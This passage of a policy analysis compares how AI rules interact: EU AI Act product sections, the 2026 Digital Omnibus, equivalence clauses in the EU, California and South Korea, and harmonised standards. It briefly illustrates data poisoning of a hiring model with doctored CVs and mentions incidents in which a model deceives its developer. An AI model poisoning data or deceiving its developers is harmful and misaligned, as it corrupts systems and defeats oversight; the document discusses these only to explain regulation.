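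The remaining argument is that state laws are insurance against a federal government that does little. Axios reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies, and the Secretary of Commerce has generally played down AI safety concerns. Trahan's office answers that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Under the FRONTIER Act they could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But they could not bring a case over a violation while the federal Attorney General was already suing the same developer for it, and they could enforce only the federal standards, even if Commerce wrote weak ones.

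Under the bill, the largest developers would not need a licensed assessor until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for new clients. If state audit duties ended when the bill became law, Illinois could lose its audits long before the federal assessments began. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties were in operation. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants any preemption to be narrow and conditional.

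## How the EU divides products between the AI Act and sector law

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product safety laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. For products under Section A laws, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply together with the sector law. For products under Section B laws, almost none of the AI Act applies directly, and its requirements reach manufacturers only through later changes to the sector rules. Lawmakers had to write this division into the Act because lex specialis cannot rank a law on a technology against a law on a product, as the X-ray software example showed.

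Section A now contains 11 laws on medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and other products. Section B covers cars, tractors, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. In both sections, AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the sector law requires an outside body to assess the product.

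### How the two sections work

Suppose a company makes lift doors that use AI to avoid closing on passengers. Lifts are in Section A, so the company must meet the lift rules as well as the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. As with the X-ray software, one conformity assessment and one set of documents can cover both laws.

A company that makes AI for aircraft has no such duties under the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives the current wording of Article 2(2). Under that wording, only the classification test, a new provision on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend the sector laws, apply to Section B products. The provisions on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under an authority's supervision,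 also apply once the sector law includes the AI requirements.

The amendments to the aviation law oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. This duty is weak because the Commission could, for example, consider the requirement for logs and decide that aviation needs something different. According to the European Parliament and Council's preamble, the Commission must also respect the sector's technical features and leave the existing authorities in charge. The aviation law sets no deadline for the Commission to act.

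Section A therefore makes protection automatic, though it creates some duplication. Section B can remove that duplication, but only if someone writes good replacement rules.

### The 2026 compromise

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this division. In March 2026, Parliament voted to move every Section A law to Section B, but the member states' governments had not proposed moving any. In May, the negotiators agreed to move only machinery. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

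Besides postponing the high-risk requirements and creating Article 4a on bias testing, the regulation makes many smaller changes. It bans AI tools that produce non-consensual intimate images, lets small and mid-sized companies file simpler technical documentation, and softens the duty to train staff in using AI. It also gives the Commission's AI Office more supervisory power.

Companies whose products stay in Section A received two concessions. The Commission may limit some of the AI Act's duties where a sector law already gives equivalent protection. By 1 August 2027 it must also publish guidelines on fitting the AI Act's risk and quality management requirements into companies' existing systems.

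In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. That is fair for toys or lifts, where little but the date will change until the Commission acts, but less fair for machinery, which has a new legal regime.

### What counts as equivalent protection

The power to limit duties is in the new Article 2(13). It covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data, logs and human oversight, and Articles 17 to 25, on quality management and the duties of importers and others in the supply chain. There are two conditions:

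- A Section A law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
- The limitation must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

The regulation does not define "equivalent". It could mean that the sector law contains a similar duty or achieves a similar result by other means. TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026), a study from a German group linked to the certification industry, found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A, and only partial coverage in the twelfth, on machinery. If equivalence required AI-specific rules, the Commission could hardly limit anything.

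The wording favours the second reading because it compares levels of protection. A rule that lift doors must not crush passengers protects them whether a simple sensor or a neural network controls the doors. But the comparison is made separately for each AI Act duty, so strong rules on one subject cannot make up for missing rules on another.

For the chest X-ray software, for example, the Commission could probably let the maker skip the parts of the AI Act's quality management rules that repeat the MDR's. It could not do the same for automatic logs, because the MDR has no comparable general duty. Equivalence would be harder to judge for training data. The MDR requires clinical evidence, which might reveal that the program performs badly on images from portable machines, but it does not require the maker to examine the training data, which would help to explain why. A regulator could call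 the MDR's protection equivalent if the goal were only to find the fault, but not if the maker were also expected to prevent it.

Several AI Act duties protect patients from discrimination as well as injury. Because the first condition refers to "health, safety or fundamental rights", a manufacturer might argue that equal protection of health is enough to justify removing one of these duties. The second condition should stop the Commission from doing so on health grounds alone.

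Each side in a dispute over a particular duty will also be able to cite a recital in the preamble. Under Recital 5, some sector laws may protect people as well as the AI Act does. Recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing the sector laws "without duplicating them", which, taken literally, would leave nothing to limit.

The Commission decides what is equivalent, and manufacturers cannot exempt themselves. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts that specify the AI systems and duties affected and the extent of each limitation. The adopted text calls for delegated acts, although some summaries mention implementing acts. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto a delegated act, whereas committees of national officials oversee implementing acts. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object and can extend the period by another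 three. If the Commission uses all its time and either institution extends the period, manufacturers might not learn which duties they can skip until February 2028, six months before the duties apply. Manufacturers that prepare earlier may therefore do unnecessary work.

The Commission cannot use Article 2(13) to limit the duties of organisations that use AI, or the duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents.

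### Emergency braking on a forklift

Trade unions have objected most strongly to the move of machinery to Section B. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a warehouse forklift that uses AI to detect people and brake in an emergency. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise them, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault.

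The braking system is a safety component under either part of the new definition, because its purpose is to prevent injuries and its failure endangers people. The unions had feared a narrower definition, and lawmakers did exclude AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance where safety is not involved. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer that sold pedestrian detection as driver assistance would have to argue that a failure creates no danger because the driver is watching, which is hard to reconcile with fitting an emergency brake.

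To count as high-risk, the braking system must also require outside assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires such assessment for safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether that includes a model that stops learning before sale, as many do. If it does not, the forklift's AI would not be high-risk under either Section A or Section B.

If machinery had stayed in Section A, and assuming the system is high-risk, the manufacturer would have had to check that its training images included people who are crouching, poorly lit or half hidden by boxes. It would have had to state how accurate the system is, build in logs that help to trace failures, and monitor how the forklifts perform after sale. It would also have had to report serious incidents, but not this one, because a near miss that harms nobody does not meet the definition.

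Now the manufacturer answers to the Machinery Regulation alone. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the AI Act's "relevant requirements" for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Their level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's standards will be presumed to meet the new requirements.

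### Whether workers are left in a gap

The move to Section B has not reduced workers' protection so far, because the regulation that made the move also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for products in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until the classification rules apply, no AI system counts as high-risk, as Commission officials explained in slides published by the Council of the European Union. A forklift in Section A would therefore not have been subject to high-risk requirements in 2027 either. The ETUC calls the period before August 2028 a "two-year limbo" in which manufacturers of AI safety components have no equivalent legal regime. This is misleading about the effect of the move, because workers lost a year of protection through the postponement.

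The forklift is still regulated in the meantime. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, notes that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full. A forklift that fails to stop for people can breach them whatever technology controls its brakes. The Machinery Regulation also contains some rules for self-evolving systems, including a duty to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. This partly answers the ETUC's complaint about missing records, but the data are kept so that authorities can check conformity, and the rule would give a safety representative investigating the near miss no right to see them.

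The unions are on firmer ground about what happens after August 2028. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, objects that the AI Act's safeguards will no longer apply automatically to machinery. If the Commission is late, the consequences differ by product:

| | Section A, such as medical devices | Machinery | Aircraft, in Section B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of AI requirements | The AI Act, alongside the sector law | New requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Commission rules under aviation law |
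| Commission's duty | May limit duties covered by equivalent rules | Must reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements | Must take the AI Act's requirements into account |
| Deadline | Limits due by 2 August 2027 | Requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 | None |
| If the Commission does nothing | The AI Act applies in full from August 2028 | No new AI requirements | No new AI requirements |

If the Commission misses the equivalence deadline, manufacturers bear the burden of following both laws in full, while if it misses the machinery deadline, workers bear the risk. Somebody could sue the Commission for failing to act, but a judgment would take time and would not itself supply the missing requirements.

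To be sure of having requirements in place by 2 August 2028, the Commission would need to submit them by early April, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act on machinery and can extend this by two more. Neither institution can amend a delegated act, so if Parliament rejected the requirements as too weak in June 2028, there would be none in August. According to the ETUC's article, the Commission had started work on the change by August 2026.

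The replacement could also be weaker than the original. The words "reflected" and "consistent" allow the Commission to adapt requirements instead of copying them. The delegated acts must amend an annex on machine safety, where it is awkward to express duties about the manufacturer's conduct, such as monitoring products after sale. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that harm from AI does not fit neatly into product safety law. This matters little for the forklift's braking system, because one that often fails to detect workers in wheelchairs is unsafe as well as discriminatory, but it matters more for AI that treats people unfairly without injuring them. Some of that AI should still fall directly under the AI Act. For example, if the forklift also scored its drivers' performance, that function would be high-risk as a listed employment use, which the move to Section B does not affect.

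The delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk AI. Under Article 26, the warehouse would have had to keep the system's logs, tell workers' representatives before bringing it into use and assign competent people to oversee it. The Machinery Regulation is a poor place for such duties because it deals mainly with those who make and sell machines. Worker safety law includes some similar duties, and Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states give workers stronger protection. But unless member states or employers act, the representatives in the ETUC's example may lose their right to be told about the system.

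### The argument over the other products

Parliament's plan to move every Section A law drew warnings from BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and 31 other organisations in the *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 8 April. The signatories included TÜV Verband and the TIC Council, which represent testing and certification bodies, as well as European associations of doctors and hospitals. They argued that lawmakers would have to amend around twelve laws to restore the AI requirements, and that the results would differ between sectors. They also warned about toys, because the EU's new toy safety law relies on the AI Act to classify toys with AI safety components as high-risk. Moving toys would have removed that protection unless lawmakers replaced it.

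ALLAI's *Open Letter*, which TÜV and the inspection company Dekra also signed, added that Section B sets no deadline for the replacement rules. Lawmakers addressed this objection for machinery by adding a deadline.

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industries, made the industry case in a *Q&A* (2026) published a day after the April letter. It wanted one compliance route with the same requirements, and argued that nobody considers cars or aircraft to be outside the AI Act's logic merely because they are in Section B. It also pointed out that the certification bodies profit from extra assessments. They do, and DIGITALEUROPE's own members pay for those assessments, so both sides have a financial interest.

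The industry group DIGITALEUROPE claimed that manufacturers must run two separate procedures that "cannot be merged into one", but it weakened this claim later in the same document by describing the AI Act's integrated assessment. Its remaining complaint is that integration saves steps without removing duplicated requirements. Article 2(13) now offers a way to remove them.

The cost figures are also doubtful. In April the association estimated that a company with 50 employees would face nearly €600,000 in initial compliance costs and €150,000 a year after that. In May, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the machinery deal because it would save a typical small company up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. The deal cannot save the whole initial cost if the requirements stay in place, as the association insists, because a company would still pay to examine its data, keep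 logs and manage AI risks. It would save only the duplicated part, which the association did not estimate separately.

Its point about standards has more substance. Some sector laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For products in Section A, manufacturers can do this only if they also apply standards or official specifications covering the AI Act's requirements, and those are late. Until they exist, a company that could otherwise assess its own product may need an outside body to do it.

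DIGITALEUROPE also reported that Parliament's version would have stopped the Commission from exceeding the AI Act's requirements in sector rules. The Act would then have set maximum as well as minimum requirements for dangerous products. The machinery provision that lawmakers adopted has no such limit, although manufacturers may argue that "consistent" protection means no more than the AI Act requires.

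### Medical devices

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the dispute continues in a separate bill. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the MDR and the regulation on diagnostic tests, which would move both to Section B. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expects that revision to be the main forum for settling the question.

Under the proposal, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply to devices only if the Commission later adopted an act applying them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The MDR would continue to apply in full to the X-ray software. The manufacturer would no longer have direct duties under the AI Act to examine its data for bias or to design against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Automation bias is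 a serious concern here because a radiologist may read an image less carefully if the software has not flagged it.

BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter of 15 July, asks lawmakers to drop the move. The signatories, who include doctors, pharmacists and hospitals, argue that later Commission acts could not replace everything, because the device rules give no basis for the duties of hospitals that use the software or for the protection of fundamental rights. They also object to reopening a question that lawmakers had just settled. According to the letter, the draft opinion of Parliament's consumer protection committee also rejects the move.

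DIGITALEUROPE's strongest argument is that there may be too few notified bodies to assess AI medical devices. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies that assess medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act. If the others stop assessing AI devices, manufacturers will queue for the remaining ones. The association pointed out that certification times doubled and costs rose by 260% when the MDR replaced the older directives. Adding AI requirements is a much smaller change, but delays still matter for safety because patients go without useful devices.

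Moving devices to Section B would let all 44 bodies assess AI devices, but more than half would not have shown that they met the AI Act's tests of competence. The July regulation deals with the shortage more directly by letting existing medical notified bodies assess AI requirements for now if they meet certain conditions. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation, and a body that works under several product laws needs to apply only once.

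Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the association of medical notified bodies, also identifies designation as the real difficulty. It argues that the choice of section does not affect what developers must do, because the AI requirements would either apply directly or move into the MDR. This is true only if the Commission transfers all of them.

The two laws' ideas of risk are closer than DIGITALEUROPE suggests. It sees a contradiction because the AI Act requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, while the MDR accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. But the AI Act also allows a residual risk that is judged acceptable, and the MDR also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. For example, neither law requires the maker of the X-ray software to flag nearly every image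 in order to catch a few more collapsed lungs, since the alerts would then be useless. Joint guidance or an adapted standard could deal with the differences in wording without moving the product.

If lawmakers move medical devices to Section B, the machinery provisions are a better model than the older parts of that section because they oblige the Commission to act by a fixed date. Keeping devices in Section A until the replacement requirements apply would be even safer. If the replacement act were then late or vetoed, manufacturers would still have duplicated work, but patients would keep their existing protection. Lawmakers would still need to decide where to put the duties of hospitals, which the MDR was not written to regulate.

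## Counting compliance with one rule as compliance with another

An equivalence clause keeps both laws in force, unlike a rule that divides products between them, and treats a company that complies with one law as having complied with part of the other. Lawyers also call this deemed compliance. Lawmakers in Europe, California and South Korea have already written equivalence clauses into statutes, and Article 2(13) of the AI Act lets the Commission do something similar later by delegated act.

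Such a clause has to specify which rule a company may follow, which duty that satisfies, who confirms that the company follows the rule, and what happens if someone later weakens it. Drafters can easily overlook the last point. Suppose a town exempts restaurants from its own kitchen inspections if they pass the county's. If the county replaces its inspection with a questionnaire, the exemption continues, even though the town never decided to lower its hygiene standards.

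| Clause | Rule that counts | Duty it satisfies | Who confirms compliance | If the rule is weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 12 (EU) | That act's security requirements | The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor for some products | The AI Act's level of protection still applies |
| AI Act, Article 17(4) (EU) | Financial rules on internal governance | Most of the quality management duty | Financial supervisors | The AI Act duty weakens too |
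| SB 53 (California) | A federal reporting rule designated by the state | Reporting critical safety incidents | The developer declares its choice and the state can enforce it | The state must withdraw the designation |
| AI Basic Act, Article 34(3) (South Korea) | Sector laws listed in a decree | Some or all duties on high-impact AI | Probably the sector regulator | The government would have to amend the decree |

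### Cybersecurity in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Under Article 12 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the law on the security of digital products, a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 on three conditions:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements, such as protection against unauthorised access.
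- The manufacturer's processes for finding and fixing vulnerabilities meet that act's requirements too.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The condition on the declaration matters most, because the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements cover software in general, while Article 15 lists attacks specific to AI. In one of these, data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data so that the system learns something false. Suppose a hiring program runs on an employer's own computers and retrains itself on past applications. Even if its maker encrypts the data, controls logins and fixes bugs quickly, an attacker could submit hundreds of doctored CVs to skew the next version. The maker must also address that attack before it can use the clause. The clause therefore reduces the maker's paperwork more than its security work.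 It also handles the problem of a weakened rule, since Article 15 would remain the benchmark if lawmakers cut back the Cyber Resilience Act.

The clause does not cover accuracy or robustness, and it does not apply to the X-ray software, a medical device outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A hiring service that customers use only through a web browser will generally fall outside the act too, so its maker must meet Article 15 directly.

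The AI Act's conformity assessment usually covers the security requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, and makers of hiring software carry out that assessment themselves. There is an exception for products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as identity management software. If the AI Act would let the maker assess such a product itself but the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter check, the stricter check applies to security.

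Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, according to *Art. 12 CRA*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provision. The AI Act's requirements for listed uses begin nine days earlier, so a company that launches an AI hiring program in those nine days cannot rely on Article 12. The gap will probably cause no trouble, but it suggests that lawmakers did not check the two timetables against each other.

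### Quality management in banks

The AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and records, with named people responsible for them. This duty applies to a bank that builds its own credit-scoring software. Financial law already regulates how banks organise themselves, so Article 17(4) counts compliance with those governance rules as compliance with most of the quality management duty. Bertelsmann Stiftung called this an effective integration of two laws and suggested that the Commission or national supervisors could do much the same in other sectors through implementing rules or guidelines.

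The bank must still set up three parts of the quality management system as the AI Act describes them: risk management, monitoring of the software once it is in use, and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 17(4) also doesn't affect the requirements for the software itself, so the bank has to examine the training data and test the software's accuracy like any other maker.

Unlike the cybersecurity clause, this one contains no test of equivalent protection. Governance rules for banks exist mainly to keep banks sound. A bank could carefully control losses from its scoring model and pay little attention to people the model wrongly refuses, because a refused loan seldom shows up as a loss. The risk management duty covers much of that problem, and Article 17(4) also requires banks to take account of harmonised standards. But the clause refers to whatever financial rules are in force, so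 if lawmakers simplified bank governance, they would also shrink the AI Act duty, and nobody would have to compare the protection before and after.

Only financial institutions can use the clause. A software company that sells an identical scoring model to banks must build the whole quality management system. The difference is defensible because financial supervisors regularly inspect a bank's internal organisation but ordinarily have no such access to its software suppliers.

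### Federal incident reports in California

SB 53 (as published by CounselStack, a legal database) lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that frontier developers can follow instead of the state's rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, but they need not include reporting to California.

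1. The developer declares to the office that it intends to comply through the designated federal rule.
2. To the extent that it meets the federal rule, it also complies with California's reporting section.
3. If it breaks the federal rule, it violates California law.
4. If the federal rule stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

California's clause is the most careful of the four. The state keeps the power to enforce, and it must withdraw its acceptance of the federal rule if the federal government weakens that rule. Federal guidance is normally voluntary, but a developer that chooses to comply through designated guidance makes that guidance binding on itself in California. Under the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, by contrast, the state would lose its own reporting rule and could not restore it if the federal one proved weak.

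Congress has not passed a federal reporting law for the office to designate, although agency guidance could qualify. Deciding what is "substantially equivalent" would be difficult. Suppose a federal rule gave developers 72 hours to report any incident. That is stricter than California's ordinary 15-day deadline but looser than its 24-hour deadline when lives are in immediate danger. The office might accept the federal rule if it compared the rules as a whole, but not if it compared them deadline by deadline. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have been easier to reject, because it left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer.

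Accepting federal reports could also leave California less well informed. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and incidents that developers report only to a federal agency would be missing from it unless the agency passed them on. The clause also applies only to California, so a developer that satisfied the state through a federal rule would still have to check what New York and Illinois accept.

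### Regulated sectors in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as hiring, lending, medical devices and transport. Article 34 requires these companies to manage risks, explain the system's results, protect users, assign people to oversee the system and keep records. Under Article 34(3), a company has met these duties if it has taken "measures equivalent to those" in the article, as set out by presidential decree. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) translates Article 34(3) in full.

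The decree covers digital medical products, nuclear power facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Companies in these sectors are exempt from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sector's law. The government therefore decides equivalence for a whole sector at once, so individual companies do not have to argue for it.

It is less clear how similar the sector rule must be. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) referred to "identical or similar measures" under other laws, while Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the decree's test as "substantially similar measures". Translation may account for some of the difference, but similar measures may not protect people equally well. Two laws can both require a risk management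 plan but set very different requirements for it. The ministry consulted the regulators for finance, medicines, nuclear safety and personal data, but lending is not among the four sectors in Park's account, so a lender with high-impact AI would have to follow both sets of rules.

A second deeming rule applies along the supply chain. If a system's developer has taken the required measures, a company that offers the system to customers without substantially changing its functions may count as having taken the corresponding ones. This prevents two companies from writing the same risk plan. However, it could miss a problem, because a system's risks can change even when its functions do not. For example, a hiring program tested on applicants for office jobs might work badly for warehouse jobs.

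The Korean clause has had little practical effect so far. The ministry reads "high-impact" narrowly and has said that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify. Those cars are also on the decree's list, so companies can avoid at least some of the duties for them by complying with the law on self-driving vehicles. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the ministry will also hold back from fines and most investigations for at least a year, except in cases such as loss of life.

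Park's main criticism of the Act is that its duties mostly protect "users", a word the ministry takes to include businesses that buy AI. For the X-ray software, the protected user would be the hospital, and the patient would get little direct protection. Medical device law is meant to protect patients, so exempting makers that comply with it might leave patients no worse off, even if the two sets of duties look rather different.

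Unlike California's law, Article 34 contains no duty to revoke. If South Korea relaxed its rules on self-driving cars, the exemption would stand until the government amended the decree or a court held that the measures were no longer equivalent.

### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard has much the same effect as an equivalence clause, except that the document a company follows is not itself a law. The standard gains legal effect in stages.

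1. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC that lists the legal requirements the standards must cover. It first did so for the AI Act in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and has since replaced that request with a new one, M/613.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies send the experts, who work by consensus.
3. Each draft goes to public enquiry, in which outsiders can read it and the national bodies comment and vote.
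4. The national bodies normally hold a final vote on the revised text, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements and cites it in the Official Journal.
6. From then on, authorities must presume that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

A company that follows a draft standard, or a published one that the Commission has not cited, gets no presumption of conformity. It can still use the document to organise its work and explain its choices. Even when the presumption applies, it is rebuttable, so an authority can act against an unsafe system that follows every clause of a standard, but it has to show what is wrong. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on logging creates no presumption about training data.

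### What exists and what is late

Seven main draft standards are meant to cover the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Six deal with quality management, risk management, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, datasets, and bias, and the seventh combines logging, transparency and human oversight. In early 2026 Nannini and colleagues reported that CEN and CENELEC had taken exceptional measures to speed up the work, allowing six of the most delayed drafts to be published after a successful enquiry vote, without a final vote. The two bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

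Member states were also late in setting up authorities and assessment systems. The European Parliament and Council said the two delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Once the standards are published, companies must still wait for the Commission to cite each one. If the Commission did so in mid-2027, a maker of hiring software would have about half a year to adapt.

One reason for the delay is that nobody has settled what the standards should measure. In *MARLA*, a proposed scheme for learning from how the AI Act works in practice, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) note that bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability have many measures but no agreed thresholds. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a pass mark, while a lawyer reading the same requirement will think about legal duties and the state of the art, and neither can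 easily tell whether the other's answer is good enough. Standards writers have to reconcile the two, and Buscemi and colleagues warn that fixing thresholds too early also has risks.

Standards can also lag behind the technology. Nannini and colleagues note that the working drafts of the cybersecurity standard did not yet reflect detailed classifications of attacks on AI agents, which researchers published after the drafting cycle. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a think tank, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. If so, a company could hold a presumption of conformity for an agent with known weaknesses. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation, but only after someone notices the problem.

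Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards are missing or inadequate, and these give the same presumption of conformity. They would probably be quicker to produce, but the Commission would have to resolve the measurement questions that have slowed the standards committees.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework can do

Companies that cannot wait for European standards often turn to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Both help with compliance, but neither gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

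An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a maker of hiring software has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. It does not establish that the software meets the AI Act's requirements on data and accuracy, which apply to each system. The definitions of risk also differ. ISO's management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company following ISO's definition could rank the unfair rejection of a few applicants as a minor risk because it hardly threatens the company's objectives, but under the AI Act the risk depends on the harm to the applicants.

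The NIST framework organises risk work around four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It isn't based on a particular law, so how much it helps with compliance depends on the duty. The South Korean ministry used it as one source for its guidelines on high-impact AI. Park finds that the guidelines' risk management items correspond to it reasonably well, but those on explanation and user protection differ substantially. A company that already follows NIST would have done much of the Korean risk work but would need new material for the rest.

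American states have given such documents some legal weight, though less than an equivalence clause does:

- The Texas act that prohibits AI built to produce illegal deepfakes protects a company that discovers its own violation through internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI.
- SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their safety plans incorporate standards and best practices, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. The developer has to explain its use of standards, but using them does not by itself satisfy the law.
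- Under California's SB 813, companies can volunteer for an audit by a body with state credentials. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company over harm from its AI.

California's approach to audits avoids the main danger of deemed compliance, because a court can ignore a careless audit. But companies have less reason to volunteer for an audit if passing it guarantees them nothing.

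### Conflicts that standards create

Two standards can implement the same legal duty and still give different results for the same system. Suppose one standard for bias in hiring software fails any program that selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another, while a second fails a program only if the difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

- With 10,000 applicants in each group, a program selects 30% of younger and 25% of older people. The ratio is 0.83, so it passes the four-fifths test. A gap of that size across so many people is very unlikely to be chance, so it fails the other test.
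- With 20 applicants in each group, it selects six younger and four older people. The ratio is 0.67, so it fails the four-fifths test, but chance could easily explain a difference of two people, so it passes the other.

A company that had to meet both standards could do so by narrowing the gap, but one allowed to choose between them could pick whichever its software passed. Buscemi and colleagues point out more generally that authorities who apply identical obligations differently can produce different regulatory outcomes. A standard that lets each company or assessor choose the test would not prevent such differences.

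Security standards may also diverge. ETSI, another European standards body, is writing 17 standards under the Cyber Resilience Act for products such as browsers, firewalls and routers, while JTC 21 is writing the cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. A manufacturer could follow the ETSI standard for its product exactly and still have nothing to say about data poisoning in the declaration that Article 12 requires.

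When a standards committee chooses a test for bias, it also decides how much unequal treatment the law tolerates, yet its members are not accountable to voters. CEN and CENELEC are private associations. Companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, but trade unions and civil rights groups often cannot. The drafts are also hard for outsiders to see. Nannini and colleagues could cite the clauses of the quality management draft, but confidentiality restrictions limited them to the publicly known scope of the other six. Skipping the final vote also removes an opportunity for national bodies to object.

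There are some checks. The Commission assesses a standard before citing it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had wrongly refused two non-profit organisations access to toy safety standards, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The ruling helps people read a standard once it has legal effect, but does little for those who want to influence a draft.

### Cheaper compliance without fewer regulators

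Supporters of standards can reply that these are faults in how Europe writes standards, and that shared standards still reduce costs without taking powers away from any authority. If one standard covered the overlapping quality management requirements of the AI Act and the MDR, the maker of the X-ray software could run one system and show the same records to every authority. The medical regulator could still order the device off the market, and the data protection authority could still fine the company. Unlike workers since machinery moved to Section B, patients would not depend on the Commission to write replacement rules. Park makes a similar argument about South Korea, where he thinks the government should have made its law flexible by adopting international industry standards instead of leaving legal duties and their scope vague.

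The reply is convincing when rules duplicate each other. It is weaker when they differ, because a standard that satisfies both has to include both requirements or adopt the stricter one, so the company saves less. A standard cannot help when the rules contradict each other, because no procedure could obey both laws.

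## How regulators share cases and avoid double punishment

A shared standard saves a company duplicated work but leaves every authority's powers in place. Two regulators can still demand the same files, interpret the same duty differently or each fine a company for the same failure. Regulators mostly handle these overlaps through agreements with each other, within limits set by the EU's Court of Justice.

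### Tools for sharing authority

The best-known account of the subject is *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), by the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi. They found that Congress often gives several US federal agencies authority over the same problem. Merging agencies is seldom politically realistic and can waste expertise, so Freeman and Rossi concentrate on getting agencies to work together, mainly through consultation, agreements between agencies, joint policymaking and White House supervision. European regulators also rely on lead authorities and joint investigations.

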